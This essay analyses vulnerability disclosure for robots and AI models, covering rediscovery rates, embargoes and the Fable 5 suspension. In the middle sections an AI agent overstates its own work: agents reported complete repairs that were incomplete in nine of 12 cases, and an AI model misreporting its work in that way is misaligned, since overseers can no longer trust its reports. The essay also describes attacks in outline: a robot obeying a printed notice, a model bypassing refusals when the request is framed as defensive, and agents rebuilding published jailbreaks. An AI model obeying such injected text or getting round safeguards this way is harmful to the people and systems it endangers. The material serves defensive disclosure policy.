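RoboSafe's protection may also be weaker outside a simulator. It checks each action against the simulator's record of each object's location and state. A real robot has to work this out from cameras and other sensors, which can be wrong. Guardrails that check individual actions may also intervene only after the robot has carried out part of a dangerous sequence.

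Stricter control is easier when the robot has a narrow job. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to a nurse's station. The robot's model follows a printed notice to go to a different station. The new route breaks no speed limit and causes no collision, so a safety check might allow it. AuthGuard-R compares each action with a digitally signed order, which text read by the camera can't change. The order specifies the robot, the package, the destination and the time.

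In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed the attacker's instructions 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions. The results are preliminary, and the team had yet to run its planned tests in a robot simulator. AuthGuard-R's check depends on the signed order being narrow enough and on the robot correctly identifying what is in front of it. If those conditions hold, publishing another malicious notice does little to help an attacker, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the notice is. The check protects much less when the attacker is the person who signs the order.

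Limits on speed and force don't depend on the wording of an attack either. But they wouldn't stop a robot from slowly turning on a stove or filming a guest, and many of the household dangers in the guardrail tests required neither speed nor force. An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger and can reach it.

An attacker who controls the robot's main computer may also be able to remove the limits. Laflamme warned that his attack could disable collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes another case, the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a password, steer the robot and send it commands, including the emergency stop. A second flaw could let an attacker on the local network lock out the operator and keep them from regaining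 control. INCIBE's advisory reported no fix for either flaw.

A robot maker can make speed and force limits more reliable by enforcing them on a separate controller that the main computer can't reprogram. It should also fit a physical stop button that works without the network. A finder should check these protections before telling anyone that they contain the attack, since a limit that exists only in the main software may fail along with it.

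### Choosing a rule for each repair

The repair available should decide how long the method stays private. A warning can come earlier if operators can act on it.

| Repair | What the embargo is for | Rule it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a cloud service | Repairing the servers and checking the result | A short deadline, then full publication soon after the repair |
| Firmware update | Writing the update and giving owners time to install it | Coordinated disclosure with a deadline and an installation period; an early warning if owners can take precautions |
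| Classifier on a hosted model | Training it and testing it on new variants | A fixed deadline for a general account; exact prompts only for vetted testers while variants still work |
| Replacement for a downloaded model | Letting robot makers install it or add their own checks | Private notice to those makers, then a public warning on a fixed date; exact prompts restricted while vulnerable robots remain in use |
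| Reliable limit outside the model | Confirming that the limit blocks the attack on real robots | Publication of the method once the limit is in place |
| No repair or reliable limit | Withdrawing or isolating the robots | An immediate warning to operators, with the method withheld and regularly reviewed |

The disclosure deadline for a flaw in a classifier should be a fixed date, whether or not the developer has declared the problem solved. There will nearly always be another variant to block, so an embargo that lasts until the fix is complete could last for ever. Publishing a general account on that date would let buyers know that the weakness exists and allow other developers to check for it. The account needn't include a prompt that still works.

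When an attack combines several flaws, the finder can set a separate publication date for each. Laflamme could have described Unitree's cloud error in August, told owners they still needed a firmware update, and kept the details of the remaining flaws private until owners had a few weeks to install it. This would have been safer for owners who update their robots late. Laflamme would also have needed to set a firm date for publishing the remaining details, because a vendor that has already fixed the most embarrassing flaw may feel less pressure to fix the others quickly.

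## What withholding achieves when attacks are automated

A finder who sets a publication date is betting that attackers won't get the method sooner. Attackers might find the flaw themselves, hear about it through a leak, or work it out from the vendor's fix. AI models can now do much of this work for them.

Withholding a method protects owners only until attackers have it anyway or owners have the fix, whichever comes first. If a robot maker needs 60 days to repair a flaw that attackers would take a year to find, secrecy protects owners for the full 60 days. If attackers would find the flaw in a week, secrecy protects owners for that week, and a longer embargo only keeps owners from learning that they are in danger.

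### How long a secret lasts

A simple formula gives the chance of rediscovery, meaning that somebody else independently finds the flaw during an embargo:

chance of rediscovery = 1 − exp(−rT)

T is the length of the embargo, and r is the expected number of rediscoveries per unit of time. The formula assumes that r stays constant and that people search independently of each other.

The best-known estimate of r comes from RAND, a US research organisation, which calculated in 2017 that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review led by researchers at NIST, cites this figure and explains that coordinated disclosure depends on such rediscoveries being rare. At that rate, r is about 0.059 a year. A 90-day embargo lasts 0.247 years, so rT is 0.0145 and the chance of rediscovery is 1.4%.

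| Rate of rediscovery | Chance within 90 days | Average time the secret lasts, out of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's estimate, 5.7% a year | 1.4% | 89 days |
| Ten times that rate | 13% | 84 days |
| Once every 30 days on average | 95% | 29 days |

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a higher estimate in the same year as RAND. They counted duplicate reports in widely used software such as web browsers, and concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. Over 90 days that is about 4% to 5%, so even on their estimate an embargo of that length would hold more than nine times in ten. But both estimates predate AI models that can search code well, and the true rate may now be much higher for some products.

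Not everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. If only one in ten is, the bottom row's 95% chance of rediscovery within 90 days becomes a 26% chance of rediscovery by an attacker. The rate of rediscovery can also jump during an embargo, for instance when a company releases a better model.

When others can rediscover a flaw quickly, fixing it quickly protects owners better than keeping it secret. If someone rediscovers the flaw every 30 days on average, a vendor that delivers a fix in a week faces only a 21% chance that somebody else finds it first.

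### Three reports of the same PHP flaw

Something close to the bottom row happened in 2026 to PHP, a programming language used on many web servers. Two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) gives the dates of the reports, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the dates of the attacks.

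| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif, a security firm working under an OpenAI programme, reports the first flaw |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports it too |
| 18 September | OpenAI independently reports the same underlying cause, with more ways to exploit it |
| 17 October | First known attempts to attack it |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches, and mass attacks begin shortly afterwards |

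Two more finders reported the flaw in the 71 days between the first report and the patches, or about one every 36 days. This rate can't be applied to software in general, because several teams with AI tools were examining PHP at the same time, and a flaw that only one person reports rarely makes the news. But it fits what maintainers said in the oss-security debate about duplicate reports.

Amazon recorded one attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The flaws' reference numbers leaked on 20 October, too late to have prompted the attempt. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone covered by the embargo. The PHP Foundation said it had found no publicly available working exploit, which is consistent with either explanation.

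PHP's maintainers had known about one of the flaws for much longer than 71 days. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an outside security audit found it in 2024. The maintainers didn't know of a way to run code with it, and every fix they considered risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Work stalled and restarted for months. They had about two years before anyone is known to have attacked the flaw, but no deadline forced them to choose a fix.

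### Holding back the code

A finder can publish a method and keep the working code private. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that this achieves little for many chatbot jailbreaks. In that study, AI agents turned 30 published attacks into working programs, taking 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text of the papers describing the other eight.

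Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the original code and once without.

| Average success rate | In the original papers | Rebuilt with the code | Rebuilt from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attacks with no usable code | 90.0% | | 85.6% |
| Five attacks rebuilt both ways | 77.0% | 86.3% | 66.5% |

Two of the eight text-only versions did slightly better than the originals, and the worst lost 12 percentage points. Among the five, the simplest attacks lost about five points without the code, and the most elaborate lost 49. The team chose most of the five because they were recent or had improved unusually when rebuilt, so the average loss of 20 points may be larger than is typical.

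If a finder publishes the full method for a simple jailbreak, withholding the code may delay an attacker by less than an hour, and no developer can retrain a model that quickly. For an elaborate attack, withholding the code might still leave the attacker with a much less reliable version.

These agents started from complete research papers, so the results don't apply when finders also withhold the method. Without the paper, an attacker would have to repeat much of the trial and error that Polyakov and Kuznetsov needed for their jailbreak. An AI agent could probably do some of that work, but Fang and colleagues didn't test this.

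A quickly rebuilt attack can also fail if the model has improved. Most of the original papers targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models under the same conditions, the average success rate was 79% against GPT-3.5 Turbo but 30% against the newer GPT-5.1. One attack still succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% of the time, so a developer can't assume that a new model resists every old attack.

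### Holding back the details after a patch

Someone who finds a flaw may withhold the full details even after the vendor releases a patch, as Project Zero does for 30 days. But an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

In tests, AI models have become good at writing attacks from public information. Lbath and colleagues describe an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, used public patches to write attacks on browser software within hours. In a study by the research group Epoch AI, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out.

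In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems 209 publicly known flaws, along with diagnostic information from the crash each flaw causes. The best system triggered 201 of the flaws, and the other two triggered 167 and 161. An input that triggers a flaw isn't always enough to take over a computer, and the systems' training data might have included some of the published solutions. Still, withholding an exploit probably won't slow a capable attacker for long if the finder releases the crash data.

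The length of the advisory matters less than how quickly people install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which silent automatic updates reached half the machines in 27 days and manual updates took 41. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Many machines would therefore still be vulnerable when Project Zero's 30 days expired, and some attackers wouldn't have needed its technical account.

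This also weakens the argument for silent fixes, which hide a flaw from customers but not from an attacker who uses an AI model to compare the versions before and after the fix.

PHP's experience fits this pattern, though it isn't a clean test. Mass attacks began soon after the patches, but Calif had also posted a video of a working attack by mistake the day before, according to Moussouris.

### Holding back the fact that a flaw exists

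Even a vague announcement can help an attacker who has a strong AI model. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said one of the researchers had mentioned a forthcoming PHP bug. His team found the same bugs that night with a leading model. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands".

Lorenc's account is hard to check, and Chainguard also received the patch in confidence as a distributor. But his account contrasts sharply with what happened in 2008, when Dan Kaminsky coordinated a fix for a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The patches disguised what they repaired, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public. The details stayed secret for 13 days, until a security company published them by accident.

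The same problem affects warnings to robot owners, because a useful warning names the product. A hypothetical example shows when a warning is still worth giving. Suppose a vendor needs 90 days to fix a robot, and attackers would take a year on average to find the flaw without help. If nobody warns the owners, each robot is exposed for an average of about 10 of those 90 days to an attacker who has the method.

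Now suppose a warning helps attackers find the flaw in 30 days on average. A robot is then exposed for about 61 days if its owner ignores the warning, and not at all if its owner switches it off immediately. The warning reduces total exposure only if at least 84% of owners act on it.

If attackers were going to find the flaw in 30 days anyway, however, the warning gives away very little and helps every owner who follows it. Faster automated searches therefore strengthen the case for warning owners early, even though they also make each hint more useful to attackers.

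### Flaws that only a restricted model can find

How a finder discovered a flaw suggests how long it will stay secret. If the finder needed only an ordinary subscription to an AI service, many other people can run the same search. Fewer can if the finder used a model that its developer shares only with selected partners, though that will probably not be true for long.

GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison on browser software, GLM 5.3 produced a complete attack in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, downloadable models have tended to match closed ones after about eight months.

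A delay of four to eight months is longer than a 90-day embargo, so secrecy could still work well for a flaw that only the strongest restricted model can find. But the delay would end long before owners retire a robot that nobody can patch. A finder who withholds a method should reconsider whenever a much stronger model becomes public.

### Fix and attack times have barely changed

If AI models have made attacks this much easier, public records should start to show it. Lbath and colleagues examined about ten years of these records and found far more disclosed flaws in 2026, but little change in how quickly vendors fixed them or attackers used them.

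| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed from January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Median time from report to fix | 96 to 119 days, 2016–2025 | Within the same range |
| Median time from public record to CISA's listing of an attack | 2 to 5 days, 2022–2025 | Within the same range |
| Share of listed attacks that CISA had listed by the day of the record | 24% to 30%, 2022–2025 | Within the same range |
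| Median time from public record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days, 2020–2025 | 5 days |

The fix times come from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The attack times come from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. They cover only flaws listed there within 90 days of their public record.

The fourth row matters most for embargoes. If attackers regularly rediscovered flaws during the private phase, more of the listed attacks should have come before the public record, and so far they haven't. This is the best evidence that embargoes on conventional software still work about as well as they used to.

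But the 2026 attack figures cover only records published up to mid-July. GLM 5.3 came out the following month, and the attacks on PHP began in October. The catalogue also leaves out undetected attacks and friendly rediscoveries, such as the duplicate PHP reports.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between experiments and records. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws at the same speed as before, or attackers may not yet be using these models widely or in ways the records capture. They say they can't distinguish between the two from the data.

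There are other possible reasons. An attacker may not need a new exploit on the day a patch appears, because so many old flaws are still unpatched. An experiment also usually ends when the exploit works, but a criminal still has to find targets, get past other defences and make money from the attack. Finally, a median of two to five days leaves little room for attacks to start sooner. If they now start after six hours instead of two days, a catalogue that takes time to confirm them may not show the difference.

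Attacks were speeding up well before AI models could have been the cause. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Mandiant's figures can fall while CISA's stay flat because Mandiant measures from the patch and uses an average, which a few very early attacks can lower sharply.

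It's also unclear how much of the rise in disclosures is due to AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder made up less than 3% of the total in each quarter of 2026, although most records don't name any tool.

Repairs may be starting to fall behind. In the latest quarter, the median fix at the Zero Day Initiative took 148 days, the longest in the series, but that figure is based on only six weeks of data and 28 flaws. Lbath and colleagues also found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of more selective reports. The programmes looked at different software, and some of the reports were recent, so the way of reporting may not explain the whole difference. If nobody is working on a fix, owners gain nothing from withholding, and the chance of rediscovery keeps rising.

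### Attack and repair on unpublished flaws

A model tested on public flaws may succeed by repeating a published answer from its training data. In October 2026, Heldt and colleagues reported tests in five software environments whose flaws had no public advisory or fix. Four contained flaws that the team had investigated itself, and the fifth was a purpose-built variant of a protocol. Seven AI systems had up to three hours for each task, which was scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

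| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The systems made some progress on attacks without a published method to copy, so secrecy didn't stop them completely. But the researchers had chosen software they knew contained a flaw, whereas a real attacker first has to decide where to look.

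Attack and repair scores measure different things, so a score of 0.33 for an attack isn't necessarily as good as 0.33 for a repair. Heldt and colleagues also warn that they can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because their public and unpublished tasks differed in difficulty, scoring and the systems tested.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, some agents received hints about where in the code to look. Across seven matched pairs of attacks, the attack with the hint was better in one pair, worse in two and no different in four. These results give no sign that hiding a flaw's location helps much, though seven pairs are far too few to show that it is pointless.

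The study also found that other exploits can still work after the first patch, which is a problem for anyone who plans to publish at that point. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 test periods in which the original exploit had stopped working, and another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. In some of these tests, the repair was only half finished. The agents also judged their own repairs poorly. In nine of the 12 graded cases where an agent reported completely repairing an unpublished flaw, the repair was incomplete.

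*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP also had to correct an incomplete fix, for PHP2Shell, in its November patches. Withholding an attack method therefore remains useful until a fix holds up against variants of the attack. Before publishing a method, a finder should try some variants on the patched product or ask someone else to.

### A severity scale that counts secrecy

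Anthropic has built a version of this reasoning into its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which grades jailbreaks that help with hacking from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
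- Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with?
- Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, it scores zero for capability gain and the reviewer stops there. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious then. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

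The discoverability score takes secrecy into account. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, or both.

The "and/or" is a mistake, or at least needs explaining. Suppose a trusted reporter confidentially submits a jailbreak that anyone could find in an afternoon. The jailbreak qualifies for the full score because it is easy to find, and for zero because the reporter is keeping it quiet. The full score makes more sense, since the reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding it. A low score could also lead the developer to think it has plenty of time to respond.

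Anthropic lets reviewers raise a grade but never lower it below the calculated level. They can raise it, for example, when no fix is likely soon. This is sensible because attackers have much longer to find a jailbreak that takes a year to fix than one that takes a week.

The scale would work badly for robots because Anthropic designed it for hacking. A sentence that makes a hotel robot swing its arm at a guest doesn't make anybody a better hacker, so it could score zero for capability gain and count as informational. A version for robots would have to account for what the attacker could already make the robot do, which may be a lot if the robot has few safeguards.

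### What nobody has measured on robots

None of these studies gives a rediscovery rate for robot flaws. Fang and colleagues rebuilt only text attacks on chatbots. Lbath and colleagues counted flaws across all kinds of software, and Heldt and colleagues tested no physical machines.

Robot flaws may stay secret longer than flaws in a browser or PHP. Fewer people are looking for them, and it's hard to confirm an attack without a robot. An AI agent can test thousands of inputs against a program overnight, but testing a humanoid is slower because someone has to pick it up when it falls. Simulators remove some of this difficulty, though an attack that works in one may fail on a real machine.

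Other robot flaws may be easy to rediscover. An agent can search downloaded firmware without owning the robot, and weak encryption like Unitree's would make this easier. Spoken jailbreaks are probably the easiest to find. An impatient user might find by accident the kind of rewording that worked in the RoboPAIR study.

Slow repairs also give attackers more time. Suppose a flaw like the one in the G1's radio link remains in working robots for five years. Even at RAND's low rate, the chance that somebody rediscovers it in that time is about 25%. At ten times the rate, it is well over 90%. A robot flaw can therefore be much harder to find than one in PHP and still be more likely to be rediscovered while vulnerable machines are in use.

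Robot makers and coordinators already have the information to measure how often different people report the same flaw. They would only need to record each repeat report and publish the totals each year. When finders test a redacted report on a colleague, they could also give it to an AI agent with a simulated robot. If the agent rebuilds the attack within hours, the redaction won't protect owners who have to wait three months for a firmware update.

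## Who should receive embargoed details

Anyone who learns a method during an embargo may be able to use it to protect people, but could also let it out. A finder can ask three questions about each candidate before sending anything:

- Can it act before publication? Early notice does little good if the recipient can't repair the robot, restrict it or reach the people who use it.
- Does it need the method, or only the warning? Someone who has to switch off a robot's Bluetooth doesn't need the code that exploits it.
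- What happens if it leaks or misuses the details? A recipient might lose them to a thief, use them for spying or turn them against a competitor.

### How leaks add up

If each of n recipients has the same probability p of leaking, and they leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Recipients | Each leaks with 0.2% probability | Each leaks with 1% probability |
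|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 18% | 63% |

These probabilities are invented, and real recipients differ in how likely they are to leak. One careless organisation with a 20% chance of leaking adds more risk than 20 careful ones at 1% each, so a finder may reduce the risk more by dropping the recipient most likely to leak than by simply shortening the list. Leaks also aren't always independent, because a thief who breaks into a shared mailing list gets everyone's copy.

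A second invented example shows when sharing details with a recipient is worth the risk. Suppose a flaw affects 5,000 robots, and attackers have a 10% chance of getting the method during the embargo even if nobody leaks it. An integrator, a company that installs robots and connects them to a customer's other systems, looks after 200 of them. It would take those 200 offline as soon as it heard of the flaw, but if it received the method, there is a 1% chance it would leak it.

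| What the finder sends the integrator | Chance that attackers get the method | Robots still in use | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| The full method | 10.9% | 4,800 | 523 |
| A warning only | 10% | 4,800 | 480 |

Sending the integrator the full method does more harm than good here, because it protects 200 robots but slightly endangers the other 4,800. If the integrator looked after 1,000 robots, sending the method would be better than sending nothing, but sending only a warning would be better than either.

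The benefit of a warning is also easy to lose. If the warning raised the attackers' chance from 10% to 10.5%, it would cancel the gain from protecting 200 robots. A finder should therefore start with recipients who can protect many machines. A public warning that reaches all small operators on the same day may serve them better than private notices to only a few.

### Who can act on a robot flaw

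| Recipient | What it can do during an embargo | What it usually needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrain the model or add a classifier | Exact prompts, several variants and the model's version | The prompts may also work on other companies' models |
| Robot maker | Repair firmware and cloud services, or limit the model's commands | The full method and a log of the robot's commands | It may stall while it holds the details |
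| Integrator | Change settings and connections at many sites | Affected products and precautions | Its records show where vulnerable robots are |
| Operator | Isolate the robot or stop using it | A plain warning with precautions | An attacker may be among the operators |
| Safety regulator | Press for a recall or warn the public | Evidence that people could get hurt | It may act before it understands the flaw |
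| Security agency | Coordinate repairs and warn important industries | Affected products and severity; the method if it has to verify the report | It may want the flaw for spying |
| Outside researcher | Test a repair and look for variants | The full method, once there is a repair to test | The researcher may publish early |

Model developers and robot makers usually need a working attack to check that their fix stops it, but neither necessarily needs the whole chain. In the attack Darknavy showed in Hamburg, the model's developer would have needed the sentence that took over the AI agent, but not details of the flaw in Unitree's cloud service. If each company gets only the part it needs, a leak at one doesn't reveal the complete attack.

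Operators rarely need the attack method, although a factory with hundreds of robots might want to confirm that its precautions work. The robots' maker could give the factory a harmless test that checks for the flaw without moving the robots.

A regulator that can order a recall needs to know how the robot could injure someone and how many of the robots are in use. If the maker disputes the danger, the finder can demonstrate the attack to an inspector without handing over a copy of it. A demonstration could also satisfy a security agency that wants proof. An agency that collects intelligence has an extra reason to keep a copy, because a robot with cameras and microphones could be useful for surveillance.

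Outside researchers usually can't repair the robot, but they can test whether the vendor's repair works. In Heldt and colleagues' tests, a second exploit often worked after a first repair, which is a good reason to involve one or two researchers. The vendor can wait to invite them until it has a repair ready, so that they know the attack method for days instead of months.

### The suspension of Fable 5

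In June 2026 a jailbreak report intended to improve the safeguards of the AI model Claude Fable 5 led the US government to force the model offline. Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June with safeguards that limited its help with hacking. Only selected organisations in a defensive programme called Glasswing received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable's safeguards that week. Katie Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when they presented the work as defensive. They then turned its answers into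 test scripts through several manual steps. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

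The dates after that come from Axios, Anthropic and *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Times are for the US east coast.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
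| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

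Officials said Anthropic had left them little choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). According to We Got This Covered, another official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

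There were other reasons for alarm. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for this was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had pressed for export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to the Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

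Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the evening of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that other public models could find the same flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

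The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was, though it doesn't settle who refused what. The company later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Moussouris independently judged the government's response far out of proportion to the report. The NSA may well have verified that the technique worked, but this wouldn't show that the technique gave attackers anything new.

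The government had a stronger case that Anthropic could address the behaviour. Within 18 days, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls. Moussouris had argued that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. That argument was partly right about the drawback, because Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. Nobody could have trained and tested the classifier in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could meet the first deadline only by withdrawing the model.

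Amazon had told the right company first. Its report then reached officials who could remove the model from the market but had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak justified removal. Anthropic's proposed severity scale is partly an attempt to provide that standard. An agency with that much power also needs time to compare what a jailbreak makes possible with what other models already allow. Officials heard this argument on 12 June and were not persuaded, but they had little time to test it before issuing the order.

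The finder's interests also matter. CEPA points out that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Amazon had good reasons to worry about attacks on its own cloud services, and there is no evidence that it wanted Fable withdrawn. Still, a government that receives a damaging report from a competitor should have it independently checked before acting, unless people are in immediate danger.

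Companies may become less willing to share their findings with the government if they expect a private report to end in a sudden ban. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with officials. Anthropic, however, publicly promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing.

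A similar order telling a developer to withdraw a model that controls robots would need more care, because a sudden cut-off could itself injure someone. The regulator or security agency should first find out how the robots will behave without the model.

### A suspected leak at Microsoft

Makers of security software can often block an attack before customers have installed a patch, so they have a good claim to early details. Microsoft has given such details to selected companies since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

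In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement.

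Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members of the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation and noted that most of the attack traffic came from China.

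The timing is suspicious, but an attacker who found the flaws independently could have started on the same day. Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories on the cause". FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) argues that Microsoft's later restrictions appear to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. But a company can restrict access as a precaution without knowing who was responsible.

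Microsoft had reasons for caution besides SharePoint. In 2012 it accused a Chinese member of its early-warning programme, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement. It also suspected at least two Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email software in 2021, before a worldwide hacking campaign. FDD estimates that the campaign affected tens of thousands of organisations, which suggests how much damage even a single leak from such a programme could do.

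After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members now receive a general written description when the patch comes out. The change reduces the damage a leak could do, but those members' customers may get protection later. It also doesn't stop attackers from studying the patch, which AI models have made easier.

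The change doesn't depend on finding out which company, if any, leaked. A security firm may intend to keep Microsoft's secrets but still have to obey its own government. A robot maker should therefore consider a recipient's legal duties as well as its record.

### Two weeks on the linux-distros list

Many organisations package Linux for their users, and a flaw in a shared component can affect all of them. They coordinate repairs through linux-distros, a private email list whose 20 members include Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes on the list to 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. Under the policy, finders should consider before posting what members could reasonably do in that time.

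The list's founder, who uses the name Solar Designer, gave the reasons for short embargoes in a 2012 message. Vendors that finish early don't have to hold back their fixes while others catch up, so users get the fixes sooner. A short embargo also leaves less time for a leak, for someone else to find the flaw, or for a vendor to publish by accident (Solar Designer, 2012).

Suppose each of the 20 members has a 1% chance of leaking in 90 days, and the risk is the same every day. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18% during a 90-day embargo and about 3% during a 14-day embargo.

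Most embargoes stay within the two-week limit. According to Openwall, the median embargo lasted 6.7 days for the 139 reports that the list and its slightly larger companion list handled from January to October 2026, but the longest lasted nearly 58 days.

Membership also depends on what an organisation can do with a warning. An applicant must have spent at least a year releasing security fixes within ten days of publication, and someone already trusted by the community must vouch for its representative. An organisation that only repackages another organisation's system normally has to show that early notice would help it release fixes sooner. Members may share details only with colleagues who need them to make the fix. If details leak, the member responsible must immediately tell the finder and the list, then investigate.

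When the embargo ends, the finder must publish enough for everyone else to fix the flaw, but may withhold exploit code, normally for up to 30 days. Publishing these details prevents members of the private list from keeping a permanent advantage.

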